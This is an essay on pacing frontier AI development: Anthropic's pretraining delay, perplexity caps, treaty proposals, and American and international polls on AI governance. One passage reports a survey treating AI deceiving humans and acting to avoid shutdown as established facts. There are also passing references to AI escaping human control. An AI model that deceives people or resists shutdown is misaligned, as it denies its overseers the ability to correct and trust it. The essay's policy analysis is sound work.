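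In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage giving the reasons. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial because the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. If Anthropic's nearest rival is three months behind, the delay gave up almost half of that lead. This fits the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model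 that a leader can be cautious in proportion to its lead.

Investors didn't seem to mind. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's share price proves little, but the rise is some evidence against the view that the market punishes every delay.

Amodei calls his theory of how caution can benefit a company the "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He still regards the race to the bottom as "very real". His account is plausible for practices that rivals can copy with little sacrifice, but it doesn't explain why a rival would copy a long delay.

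The delays so far have been short, and they seem to postpone dangerous AI by even less. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though its model probably understates the delay slightly (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve future models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how long these waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

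| Measure | Status | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Adopted by Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic's experiment | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic's experiment | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait | Proposed for US law | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
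| 60-day wait | Proposed for US law | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The estimates for the waiting periods assume that developers keep to them for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. All the figures come from one model with wide uncertainty, so the second paper is not an independent check on the first.

The numbers are low partly because Anthropic kept doing research during the six weeks, and because its researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, during a waiting period. The 2-to-3-day figure therefore does not show the most a company could achieve alone. But if Anthropic stopped altogether, Amodei's estimate of the gaps implies that an American rival would reach the same point within a few months, and a Chinese one within about a year.

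Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop. He had read Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks the offer is closer to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

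A government can impose a delay more bluntly. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. But these restrictions applied to what the companies could sell, and automated research happens before anything is for sale.

### Limits that competitors would share

Amodei's second essay mainly proposes legislation. He wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to undergo mandatory testing. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. A waiting period would limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models improve the next generation of models. A final principle covers pacing the frontier as a whole. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable",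 because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes AI can be built safely.

Lifland welcomes much of this but thinks Amodei relies too heavily on a domestic slowdown. In the AI Futures Project's view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would have to slow down too at some point. The disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is. The United States might manage with its own laws if a year of extra work would solve most of the problem, but only an international agreement could provide the time if it needs a decade.

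Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, writes that a company would have to show that its safeguards worked before crossing each limit, and that the limits could rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improved. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding, and say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control.

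Shared limits need a shared measure. Eight days earlier Pachocki had suggested one, as Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, explains: perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability it assigned to the piece that actually came next, then over *N* pieces:

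loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>, and perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10 and a loss of about 2.3. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5 and its loss to about 1.6. Under Pachocki's idea, developers would commit not to go below an agreed perplexity until they had reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

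He also published OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the faster rate continues, models could soon reach a limit that sounds distant.

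On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Like Pachocki, he had signed the July statement, and he published Anthropic's loss curve in return. But he objected to basing a limit on loss, because it measures a model after pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to solve science problems or write code by rewarding good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan also objected that companies could easily game the measure, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has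 alignment problems of its own.

Developers could game a limit on pre-training perplexity in crude ways. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. Pachocki concedes that comparing companies' models is also difficult. OpenAI tested its models on text from its own codebase, which a competitor or an inspector couldn't use without OpenAI's permission.

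In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that capability scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose about 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap that everyone kept to honestly would at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a much bigger change than anything a company did alone in 2026. Larsen and colleagues similarly conclude that the cap would be good but other forms of pacing would be better. They have more hope for limits on the computing power that companies devote to AI research.

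Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about measurement even though they want the same thing and are willing to show each other their data. Governments negotiating a treaty would have the same technical problem and far less goodwill.

### Opposition to any slowdown

When Amodei published his first essay in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him within a day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed slowing down two days before. Parekh, who reports all this, sides with Huang. Huang's financial interest is at least as clear as that of the people asking for limits, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies race to buy.

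One argument against slowing down AI is that it would delay medical cures. Amodei himself says that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If he is right about the cures, each year of delay would mean more deaths that AI could have prevented. Some opponents worry more about the controls a slowdown would require. Mowshowitz describes critics who see even the groundwork for an agreement as international tyranny, and viemccoy, who signed the statement, has the milder worry that safety requirements would be endless and impossible to meet.

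Governments are more likely to slow AI down once they know how. Someone who thinks any slowdown would be a mistake therefore has good reason to oppose the July statement, even though its supporters can point out that it asked only for tools. Whether a slowdown would be a mistake depends on how dangerous the technology is. In simulations by Han and colleagues, regulation did harm when the risk was low, but the researchers counted only the developers' own losses.

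Others doubt that the request will succeed. One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that the US government won't let international bodies make important decisions about a key military technology, and that the physicists who built nuclear weapons had little influence when they signed letters against them. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this would not slow AI development.

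## A survey on a treaty and an enforcement agency: autonomous weapons, 2024 and 2025

The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, has twice asked Americans about a treaty that would ban lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to pick a target and fire without a human decision. A United Nations agency would enforce the ban. The treaty does not cover AGI, but the surveys are useful here because respondents considered specific terms, including inspections, and read arguments against those terms before deciding.

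### How the survey worked

The second survey ran from 30 July to 7 August 2025, with 1,202 US adults. In what the researchers call a "policymaking simulation", respondents read a briefing on a proposal, rate arguments for and against it, score it from 0 to 10, and only then say whether they favour or oppose it. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, say that for the first survey, experts from each side of the debate reviewed the whole text. The experts checked that the briefings were accurate and balanced and that the arguments were the strongest in use, and the researchers revised the text in response.

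The Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, took about 20 minutes. It opened with the benefits of AI, the harm it has already done, and some experts' fear that people could lose control of it, which other experts consider exaggerated. The treaty came last, after five proposals for domestic regulation. By then respondents had rated eleven arguments for regulating AI and eleven against.

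The treaty would still allow weapons in which AI finds and tracks a target, as long as a person makes the decision to fire. Member states would disclose how they use AI in weapons and let the UN agency inspect them, and non-members would come under pressure to adopt the ban too. Respondents read that the proposal was modeled on treaties on nuclear and "biochemical" weapons. This overstates the precedent, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate.

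### The arguments

Respondents rated four arguments, in the order below. The 2024 survey used the same wording.

| Argument | Side | Convincing, 2024 | Convincing, 2025 | Very convincing, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that act alone are too risky; a swarm of drones could kill thousands of civilians in a city | For | 89% | 81% | 48% |
| AI weapons will be more accurate and keep soldiers safer; those who refuse to sign, or cheat, will gain an advantage | Against | 54% | 60% | 22% |
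| Existing treaties already ban weapons that cannot tell civilians from military targets | Against | 60% | 64% | 24% |
| Nobody will know how well these weapons tell them apart until they are in battle, and they may malfunction or an enemy may hack them | For | 77% | 74% | 34% |

The second argument makes the objection that matters most for AGI, that enemies would gain the upper hand. It ends, "We should not tie our arm behind our back." In 2025, 65% of Republicans, 58% of Democrats and 52% of independents found it convincing. Since 74% of all respondents went on to favour the treaty, at least 34% must have supported it despite finding this argument convincing.

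The researchers put the objection about enemies in the same paragraph as claims about accuracy, human oversight and the safety of soldiers. Someone who rated the paragraph convincing may have been thinking of the soldiers, so the 60% does not measure how many Americans fear that a treaty would help their enemies.

The survey's arguments for the treaty did not include the claim that countries would otherwise cut safety to compete with each other. The survey did include a similar claim about companies earlier, in an argument for government testing. That argument stated that AI corporations "cut corners on safety testing" to reach the market before their competitors, and 84% found it convincing in both years. It also made other points, but the result suggests that the public is easily persuaded by the race-to-the-bottom argument, at least when it is about companies.

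### How firm the 74% is

In 2025, 74% favoured the United States working with other countries to create the treaty, and 26% opposed it. Support was almost the same among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%), but lower among independents (63%). Independents were less convinced than either party by the arguments on both sides, and 46% of them had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. Their lower support may reflect a lack of interest more than any particular objection.

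Support was lower on the 0-to-10 scale, where about 66% rated the proposal above 5, 16% below 5, and 18% exactly 5, which the scale labelled "just tolerable". The final question offered only "favor" and "oppose", and hardly anyone skipped it, so some of the 74% had no strong opinion.

Ordinary polls usually make it easier for respondents to express indifference. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* lists several, including one from April 2025 in which 58% agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, 17% disagreed and 24% did neither. A few months later, 79% of the Maryland respondents favoured mandatory government tests for AI that makes important decisions about people. The questions differ, but the Maryland figures are not necessarily low estimates just because respondents had heard the objections.

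Polls without any briefing have found similar support for human control of weapons. In a poll by a US technology think tank, ITIF (2026), 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In a survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, 75% agreed with a similar statement (Rocco, *New Poll*). Someone could agree with both statements and still not want UN inspectors in American arsenals. In the ITIF poll, 49% supported researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them, which is what a country might do if it expected others to cheat.

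### The fall from 81%

In February 2024, 81% had favoured the treaty. That survey put the question to about 2,400 people, two-thirds of its sample. With random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the difference between the two years would be about three points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the seven-point fall.

But both surveys used opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer questions for rewards, rather than random samples. The panels came from different suppliers. The first survey covered registered voters, and the second covered all adults and had a response rate of 7.9%. The researchers screened out careless respondents, partly by asking whether they had won an Olympic gold medal in the past week, but this cannot make the remaining respondents typical of the country.

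If the change of sample explained the whole fall, support for the other proposals should have fallen too. It mostly didn't. The press release for the second survey, the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compares the two years on five domestic proposals, and none moved by more than four points. These totals conceal larger changes within the parties:

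| Share in favour, 2024 → 2025 | Government tests before use | Government audits | Weapons treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81% → 79% | 77% → 78% | 81% → 74% |
| Republicans | 76% → 84% | 74% → 82% | 77% → 75% |
| Democrats | 88% → 81% | 82% → 78% | 85% → 77% |
| Independents | 71% → 63% | 73% → 65% | 78% → 63% |

Republicans became much more supportive of domestic regulation, perhaps because a Republican president now ran the government that would carry it out. Their support for the treaty did not increase. In all three groups, support for the treaty changed less favorably than support for domestic tests and audits. This is the best evidence that support for the treaty itself had weakened.

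Judging by the ratings of the arguments, the reason may be that Americans became less alarmed by autonomous weapons, rather than more worried about falling behind. The share who found the argument about the weapons' danger convincing fell by eight points, while none of the five arguments for domestic testing lost more than about five. The objection about enemies gained six points, but this was not unusual, since most of the objections to domestic testing gained about as much or more.

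The treaty seems to have lost support mostly among people with weak opinions. The share who rated it above 5 out of 10 fell only from 68% to 66%, and the share who rated it below 5 stayed at around 16%. If everyone above 5 favoured the treaty and everyone below 5 opposed it, about four-fifths of those who rated it exactly 5 favoured it in 2024, compared with fewer than half in 2025.

The surveys can't show that anyone changed their mind, because they questioned different people. Nor do two surveys make a trend.

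### What hearing objections does to support

The Maryland researchers had all respondents rate arguments for and against the treaty before asking whether they favoured it, with no comparison group that skipped the arguments. The results show how many people favour the treaty after hearing both sides, but not whether this raised or lowered support.

An experiment on a different treaty comes closer to answering that. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, surveyed 1,219 Americans about joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the US government opposes. A control group read no message against the treaty. The others each read one, and three of the four messages gave the US government's reasons for opposing it. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the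 analysis and confirmed the main results:

| Message against the treaty | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Its enforcement and verification are weak | −19 points |
| The US needs nuclear weapons as protection against other nuclear powers | −17 points |
| It would undermine the existing treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons | −8 points |
| A cue about the views of a social group, with no government argument | −10 points |

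In the control group, 72% of women and 58% of men supported joining, or about 65% overall. The government's one-paragraph message about weak enforcement would therefore have lowered support to roughly 46%.

These messages were one-sided and came from the government, whereas the Maryland survey presented two unattributed arguments for each side. The nuclear result is therefore a better guide to what might happen if a president campaigned against a treaty and few people argued back. It also suggests that the Maryland survey left out the most damaging objection. In the argument about enemies, respondents read that countries might sign and then cheat, but not that the UN agency might fail to catch them. Cheating could be hard to detect because an autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one can differ only in their software.

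The messages had little effect on how people felt about nuclear weapons in general. People may likewise continue to fear advanced AI while turning against a particular treaty to control it.

### The question closest to AGI

The 2024 survey also asked about a treaty on "large-scale" AI, meaning highly intelligent and autonomous systems that some experts fear could escape human control. The proposal drew partly on one OpenAI published in 2023. According to the questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), member states would agree on rules to ensure that people could always shut such systems down, that the systems were secure against hacking and misuse, and that they did not cause major unintended harm. An international agency would inspect each country's projects.

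Respondents rated one argument for the treaty and one against it. The first was that an AI disaster in one country could spread to all of them, and 85% found it convincing. The second was that a global agency would gain sweeping power to enter private businesses, violating national sovereignty, and 58% found it convincing. In the end, 77% favoured the treaty, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

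This is only four points below the result for autonomous weapons in the same survey, which is encouraging for supporters of an AGI treaty. But respondents were not told that rivals might gain an advantage by staying out or cheating. The researchers tested that objection on the weapons treaty, where it matters less. They also left out the agency when restating the proposal just before the vote, and the final question mentioned only a treaty "to regulate large-scale AI programs". Kull and colleagues nevertheless summarise the result as support for an international organisation "with intrusive powers". Respondents had read about the inspections a minute or two earlier, but some may have been voting for the general idea of regulation.

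The 2025 survey dropped this question, so it is unclear whether support for the broader treaty fell as well.

### From weapons to AGI

The weapons survey is useful evidence about AGI in one respect. It shows that most Americans, in both parties, did not reject a treaty merely because it came with a UN agency and foreign inspectors. It can't show whether they liked the agency, put up with it for the sake of the ban, or ignored it, because respondents weren't asked about the ban alone.

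Support for an AGI treaty could easily be lower than support for a treaty on autonomous weapons. A rule that a human must decide to fire is easy to picture, but a limit on AGI depends on definitions that experts dispute. Warfare may also be an unusually favourable case, since people in a seven-country experiment preferred international rules more strongly there than for other uses of AI. And a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't affect respondents' daily lives. The survey didn't mention taxes, lost jobs or delayed medicines, all of which opponents would bring up if a government proposed to slow AI down.

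The objection about enemies would also be stronger for superintelligence. A country without autonomous weapons still has its other weapons, but one that lost a race to superintelligence might have no defence. Building it would also be more dangerous. It is hard to guess from a question about drones how respondents would weigh these two fears.

Public support has not brought the weapons treaty much closer. The United States has been developing autonomous weapons since 2023 and opposes a ban. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva and failed to authorise negotiations on a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiations or were open to them, but the convention works by consensus, and the opponents included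 the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law was enough. In 2025, 64% of Americans had found an argument similar to Russia's convincing.

A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and the parties will decide only afterward whether it should be binding. Presidents Trump and Xi have reached a separate understanding on military AI. States that want an AGI treaty could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating elsewhere, as supporters of the nuclear ban did. But the nuclear-armed states stayed out of that treaty, and the United States could stay out of an AGI treaty too.

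## Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI: the RAND survey

The Maryland researchers described one agency and let respondents accept or reject it along with the treaty. In March and April 2025, RAND, an American policy research institute, instead gave people a list of possible bodies and asked which they would trust most with advanced AI. In the results, published in July 2026, Sargent and colleagues conclude that many Americans trust international and other multi-member bodies to oversee advanced AI, even though most also want the United States to lead the world in it. The survey supports this only weakly, because the most popular answer was "none of the above".

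### What RAND asked

The 2,000 respondents were US adults from RAND's American Life Panel, and most answered on their phones. RAND weighted the answers to match the adult population by age, sex, ethnicity, education and household income.

Respondents rated how important it was that the most capable AI systems, those that rival or exceed humans, "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". On a scale up to 10, 78% gave a 6 or higher, and 48% gave a 10. Few people would object to a "responsible" entity overseeing such systems, so a high figure was likely. The question gave the US government and a non-profit organisation as examples of such an entity, and neither is international, so the 78% measures support for oversight in general.

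RAND also asked people how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, and how concerned they would be if China were. In each case 72% gave a 6 or higher, and only 15% rated American leadership below the midpoint of 5. RAND first published these results in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), and described them as a "resounding yes" to the White House's view of AI as a race the country must win. But neither question involved a trade-off, and polls that make people choose between safety and a lead over China often get a different answer.

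The main question was whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They could pick one answer from a list in random order:

- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

### The most common answer was "none of the above"

More people chose "none of the above" than any single institution, so no institution won a majority. Among the people who expressed a preference, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, while the US government and private firms had moderate support. If 30% of all respondents had chosen "none of the above", for example, just over 35% choosing a partnership would have been more than half of the rest.

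Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as the answer of people who had no opinion or preferred not to give one. This is plausible, because the list had no "don't know" option. But people who had thought about the question and trusted nobody on the list could also have chosen it. A government proposing a treaty would have to approach these two groups very differently, because people with no opinion might follow whichever party or expert they usually trust, while people who distrust every institution would probably distrust a new one.

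Both groups probably exist. A later survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that about one in five Americans said they trusted no one for guidance on AI safety. The share was 35% among people who had never used AI, which suggests a lack of interest, but it was also 30% among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects and so were not indifferent.

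Some of RAND's undecided respondents may have made up their minds since. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that 68% of Americans considered themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI in June 2026, up from 60% a year earlier.

The result for the partnerships also depends on how one groups the answers. Sargent and colleagues put the multinational and public-private partnerships together because both have several members. But a public-private partnership could consist entirely of the US government and American companies. Someone interested in treaties would do better to group it with the US government and private firms as national options, and to count only the multinational partnership as international.

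Even that option is vague. Respondents might have imagined the United Nations, a group of allies led by the United States, or a joint venture between companies, since people often use "multinational" to mean a company.

### Running AI is different from regulating it

Sargent and colleagues asked who should "manage and operate" advanced AI because they thought this would be easier to answer than a question about the structure of governance. They then present the answers as preferences about oversight, but people may want one body to operate AI and another to oversee it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear reactors but doesn't run them. A person who wanted private companies to run AI under strict international inspection would have chosen "private firms" in RAND's survey.

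The question is therefore better evidence about support for a joint laboratory than for an inspection agency. Sargent and colleagues defend their wording on the grounds that many proposals would restrict who may operate the most capable models. Licensing would do this, but a licensing body would not operate the models itself.

Americans give different answers about different jobs. In a Gallup survey from the same spring, 54% said the US government should make the rules for companies that develop AI, and 53% said the companies should agree on shared rules. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety before release, 72% chose independent experts and 48% chose the government (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Gallup's respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, while RAND's had to decide which body they trusted most.

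### What the regression adds

To find out who chose which institution, Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit regression, a method for estimating how people's characteristics relate to their choice among several options. It compares each option with a baseline, in this case "none of the above":

ln(*P*<sub>option</sub> / *P*<sub>none</sub>) = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub> × monitoring + *b*<sub>2</sub> × US leadership + *b*<sub>3</sub> × concern about China + terms for generation, income and sex

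*P*<sub>option</sub> is the probability that a person chooses the option, and *P*<sub>none</sub> is the probability that they choose the baseline. The three named variables are the person's ratings on the earlier questions. Each option has its own coefficients. One extra point on a rating adds *b* to the logarithm, which multiplies the odds by e<sup>*b*</sup>.

For monitoring and the multinational partnership, *b* is 0.208, so each extra point of importance given to monitoring multiplies the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 1.23, and five extra points multiply them by about 2.8. If one person is equally likely to choose either, an otherwise identical person who rates monitoring five points higher would choose the partnership about 2.8 times as often as "none of the above".

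Here are the multipliers for five extra points on each rating. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Option, compared with "none of the above" | Importance of monitoring | Importance of US leadership | Concern about Chinese leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 2.8* | 2.2* | 0.8 |
| Public-private partnership | 1.1 | 3.5* | 1.2 |
| US government | 1.7* | 3.2* | 2.0* |
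| Private firms | 0.6* | 2.4* | 1.7* |
| Foreign government | 0.2* | 3.4* | 1.8 |
| No oversight necessary | 0.2* | 3.8* | 1.0 |

The link between monitoring and the multinational partnership is the survey's best evidence for an international body. It is strong and very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the weaker results could be due to chance, because the regression has 60 coefficients for people's ratings and characteristics, and about three would be significant at the 5% level even if none of these factors made any difference.

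People who cared more about US leadership were more likely to choose each option, including a foreign government and no oversight at all. A desire for American dominance can hardly explain this. More likely, many people who chose "none of the above" had weak opinions about AI in general and so gave lower ratings. This supports Sargent and colleagues' interpretation of that answer, at least for some of the people who gave it.

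Respondents more concerned about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms over "none of the above", but this concern had no significant effect on choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". In a real debate, the alternative to an international body would usually be the country's own government. Dividing one multiplier by the other gives that comparison. Five extra points of concern about China multiply the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over the US government by 0.8/2.0, or 0.4, a fall of about 60%. Five extra points for monitoring raise the same odds by about 60%, which isn't enough to cancel the fall.

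Sargent and colleagues don't report whether these differences between institutions are statistically significant. They say that tensions with China may need to ease before Americans accept governance by institutions outside the United States, and their regression supports that caution better than it supports their more hopeful remarks. One of these is that even among people who see AI as a national competition, those who cared more about monitoring were more supportive of multinational governance. The regression can't show this, because it assumes that an extra point for monitoring has the same effect on everyone, however worried they are about China.

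People in households with at least $50,000 a year had more than twice the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", compared with those under $25,000. People in Generation X or older were also more likely to make that choice, with about 1.7 times the odds of Generation Z. This may mean that a multinational partnership appeals more to older and better-off Americans, or that younger and poorer ones were less inclined to choose any of the named options.

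All these results are correlations from one moment. Persuading someone that monitoring matters wouldn't necessarily make them favour a multinational body.

### International scientists as the deciders

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI, commissioned its survey of 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which roughly means AGI, and "superhuman AI", or superintelligence. One question was who should decide whether and how to develop each. This question is closer than RAND's to what a treaty would settle, because whoever decides *whether* to develop a technology can also refuse.

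For both kinds of AI, the most popular choices for who should decide were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), calls the national agencies "a very close second", so international bodies had no clear advantage over national ones. Around half of adults favoured either international or independent scientific organisations.

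The answers varied with how much people knew about what AI can already do:

| Knowledge of AI's abilities | Share of sample | Top two deciders, expert-level AI | Top two deciders, superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | International scientific organisations; independent scientific organisations | The same |
| Moderate | 61% | International scientific organisations; national agencies | National agencies; international scientific organisations |
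| Low | 15% | Technology companies; international scientific organisations | Technology companies; national agencies |

The high-knowledge group's greater support for international scientists may come from something other than knowledge of AI, since the group was also older and better educated than the rest. The knowledge test may also have favoured people who were already worried, because it counted as correct the answers that AI can deceive humans and can act to avoid being shut down. Someone who expects the worst of AI would get both right without knowing much about it. People who called themselves advanced or expert users were more open to letting technology companies decide, so familiarity with AI doesn't always lead to the same view.

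"International scientific organisations" may be popular more because they are run by scientists than because they are international. Independent scientific organisations also did well, and independent experts came first in Gallup's question about testing. Independent experts also led in *AI Governance*, a survey by the non-profit Fathom, in which 71% trusted them to govern AI, compared with 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. A treaty body made up of diplomats who answer to their governments might get much less trust than a panel of researchers.

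Fathom also tested the international part separately by asking people to choose between international coordination on AGI and full American control over the country's AI course. Coordination won 49% to 41%, and Republicans were the only group to prefer national control. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), the survey reached 2,036 people online in January and February 2026. The eight-point margin is real support for coordination, but many people are opposed, and a campaign could easily mobilise them. Support dropped sharply when the question made clear that the United States would be giving up some control, and RAND's respondents had no such reminder when they chose a multinational partnership.

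### A coalition of allies

Gallup carried out its 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation concerned with American competitiveness in technology. It questioned 3,128 adults online in April and May, according to Uchida's *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI* (2025). One question was how the United States should advance its AI technology:

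| Preferred way to advance AI | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| With a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries | 42% |
| With a smaller group of its closest allies | 19% |
| Independently | 14% |

The remaining quarter gave none of these answers. Among Democrats, 58% chose the broad coalition, compared with 30% of Republicans. But only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work alone, so that option has little support in either party.

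Vigers and Lall call this a preference for multilateralism, and it is some evidence that Americans don't insist on doing everything themselves. But respondents were choosing partners for developing AI, and the question was not about limiting it. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many of those who chose the coalition must have wanted the United States to stay ahead, and may have seen allies as a way to do it.

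A coalition of allies would also exclude China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, merging the allies' projects would usually make the race safer, but the merged project would still have China as a rival. A person who wants to build AI with Britain and Japan may not want to negotiate limits with China, let alone share a laboratory. RAND's "multinational partnership" option doesn't specify whether China would be a member, so some people who chose it may have been thinking of a worldwide body and others of something like NATO.

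## National or international rules: an experiment in seven countries

RAND's "multinational partnership" differed from the other options in several ways, so we can't tell from its popularity how much people care whether a body is international. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, isolated that feature with a conjoint experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults online in December 2025, at least 2,000 in each country. On average, they slightly preferred international rules to national ones. American and Chinese respondents, whose governments matter most to any AGI treaty, did not share this preference.

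### Choosing between two proposals

Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Every proposal had three features, each with two possible versions:

- **Purpose:** to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen technological innovation
- **Who makes the rules:** government authorities, or technology firms
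- **Level:** national, where each country sets its own rules, or international, where many countries agree on them

A computer picked the versions at random, so a pair might look like this:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety | Innovation |
| Who makes the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Over thousands of pairs, international proposals were as likely as national ones to aim at safety or to come from governments, so the other features did not bias the comparison. Lundgren and Tallberg could then calculate how often people chose a proposal when it was international, whatever else it contained.

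That share is called a marginal mean. Suppose respondents see 1,000 international proposals and choose 515, and see 1,000 national ones and choose 485. The marginal means are 51.5% and 48.5%, three percentage points apart. If nobody cared whether a proposal was national or international, both would be 50%.

### A clear preference for safety and a slight one for international rules

These invented figures are close to the real ones. Across all seven countries, respondents favoured international rules over national ones by 2.9 points, and government authorities over technology firms by the same amount. They favoured safety over innovation by 12.5 points, about four times as much. Each estimate has a margin of error of about one point, so chance is very unlikely to explain any of them.

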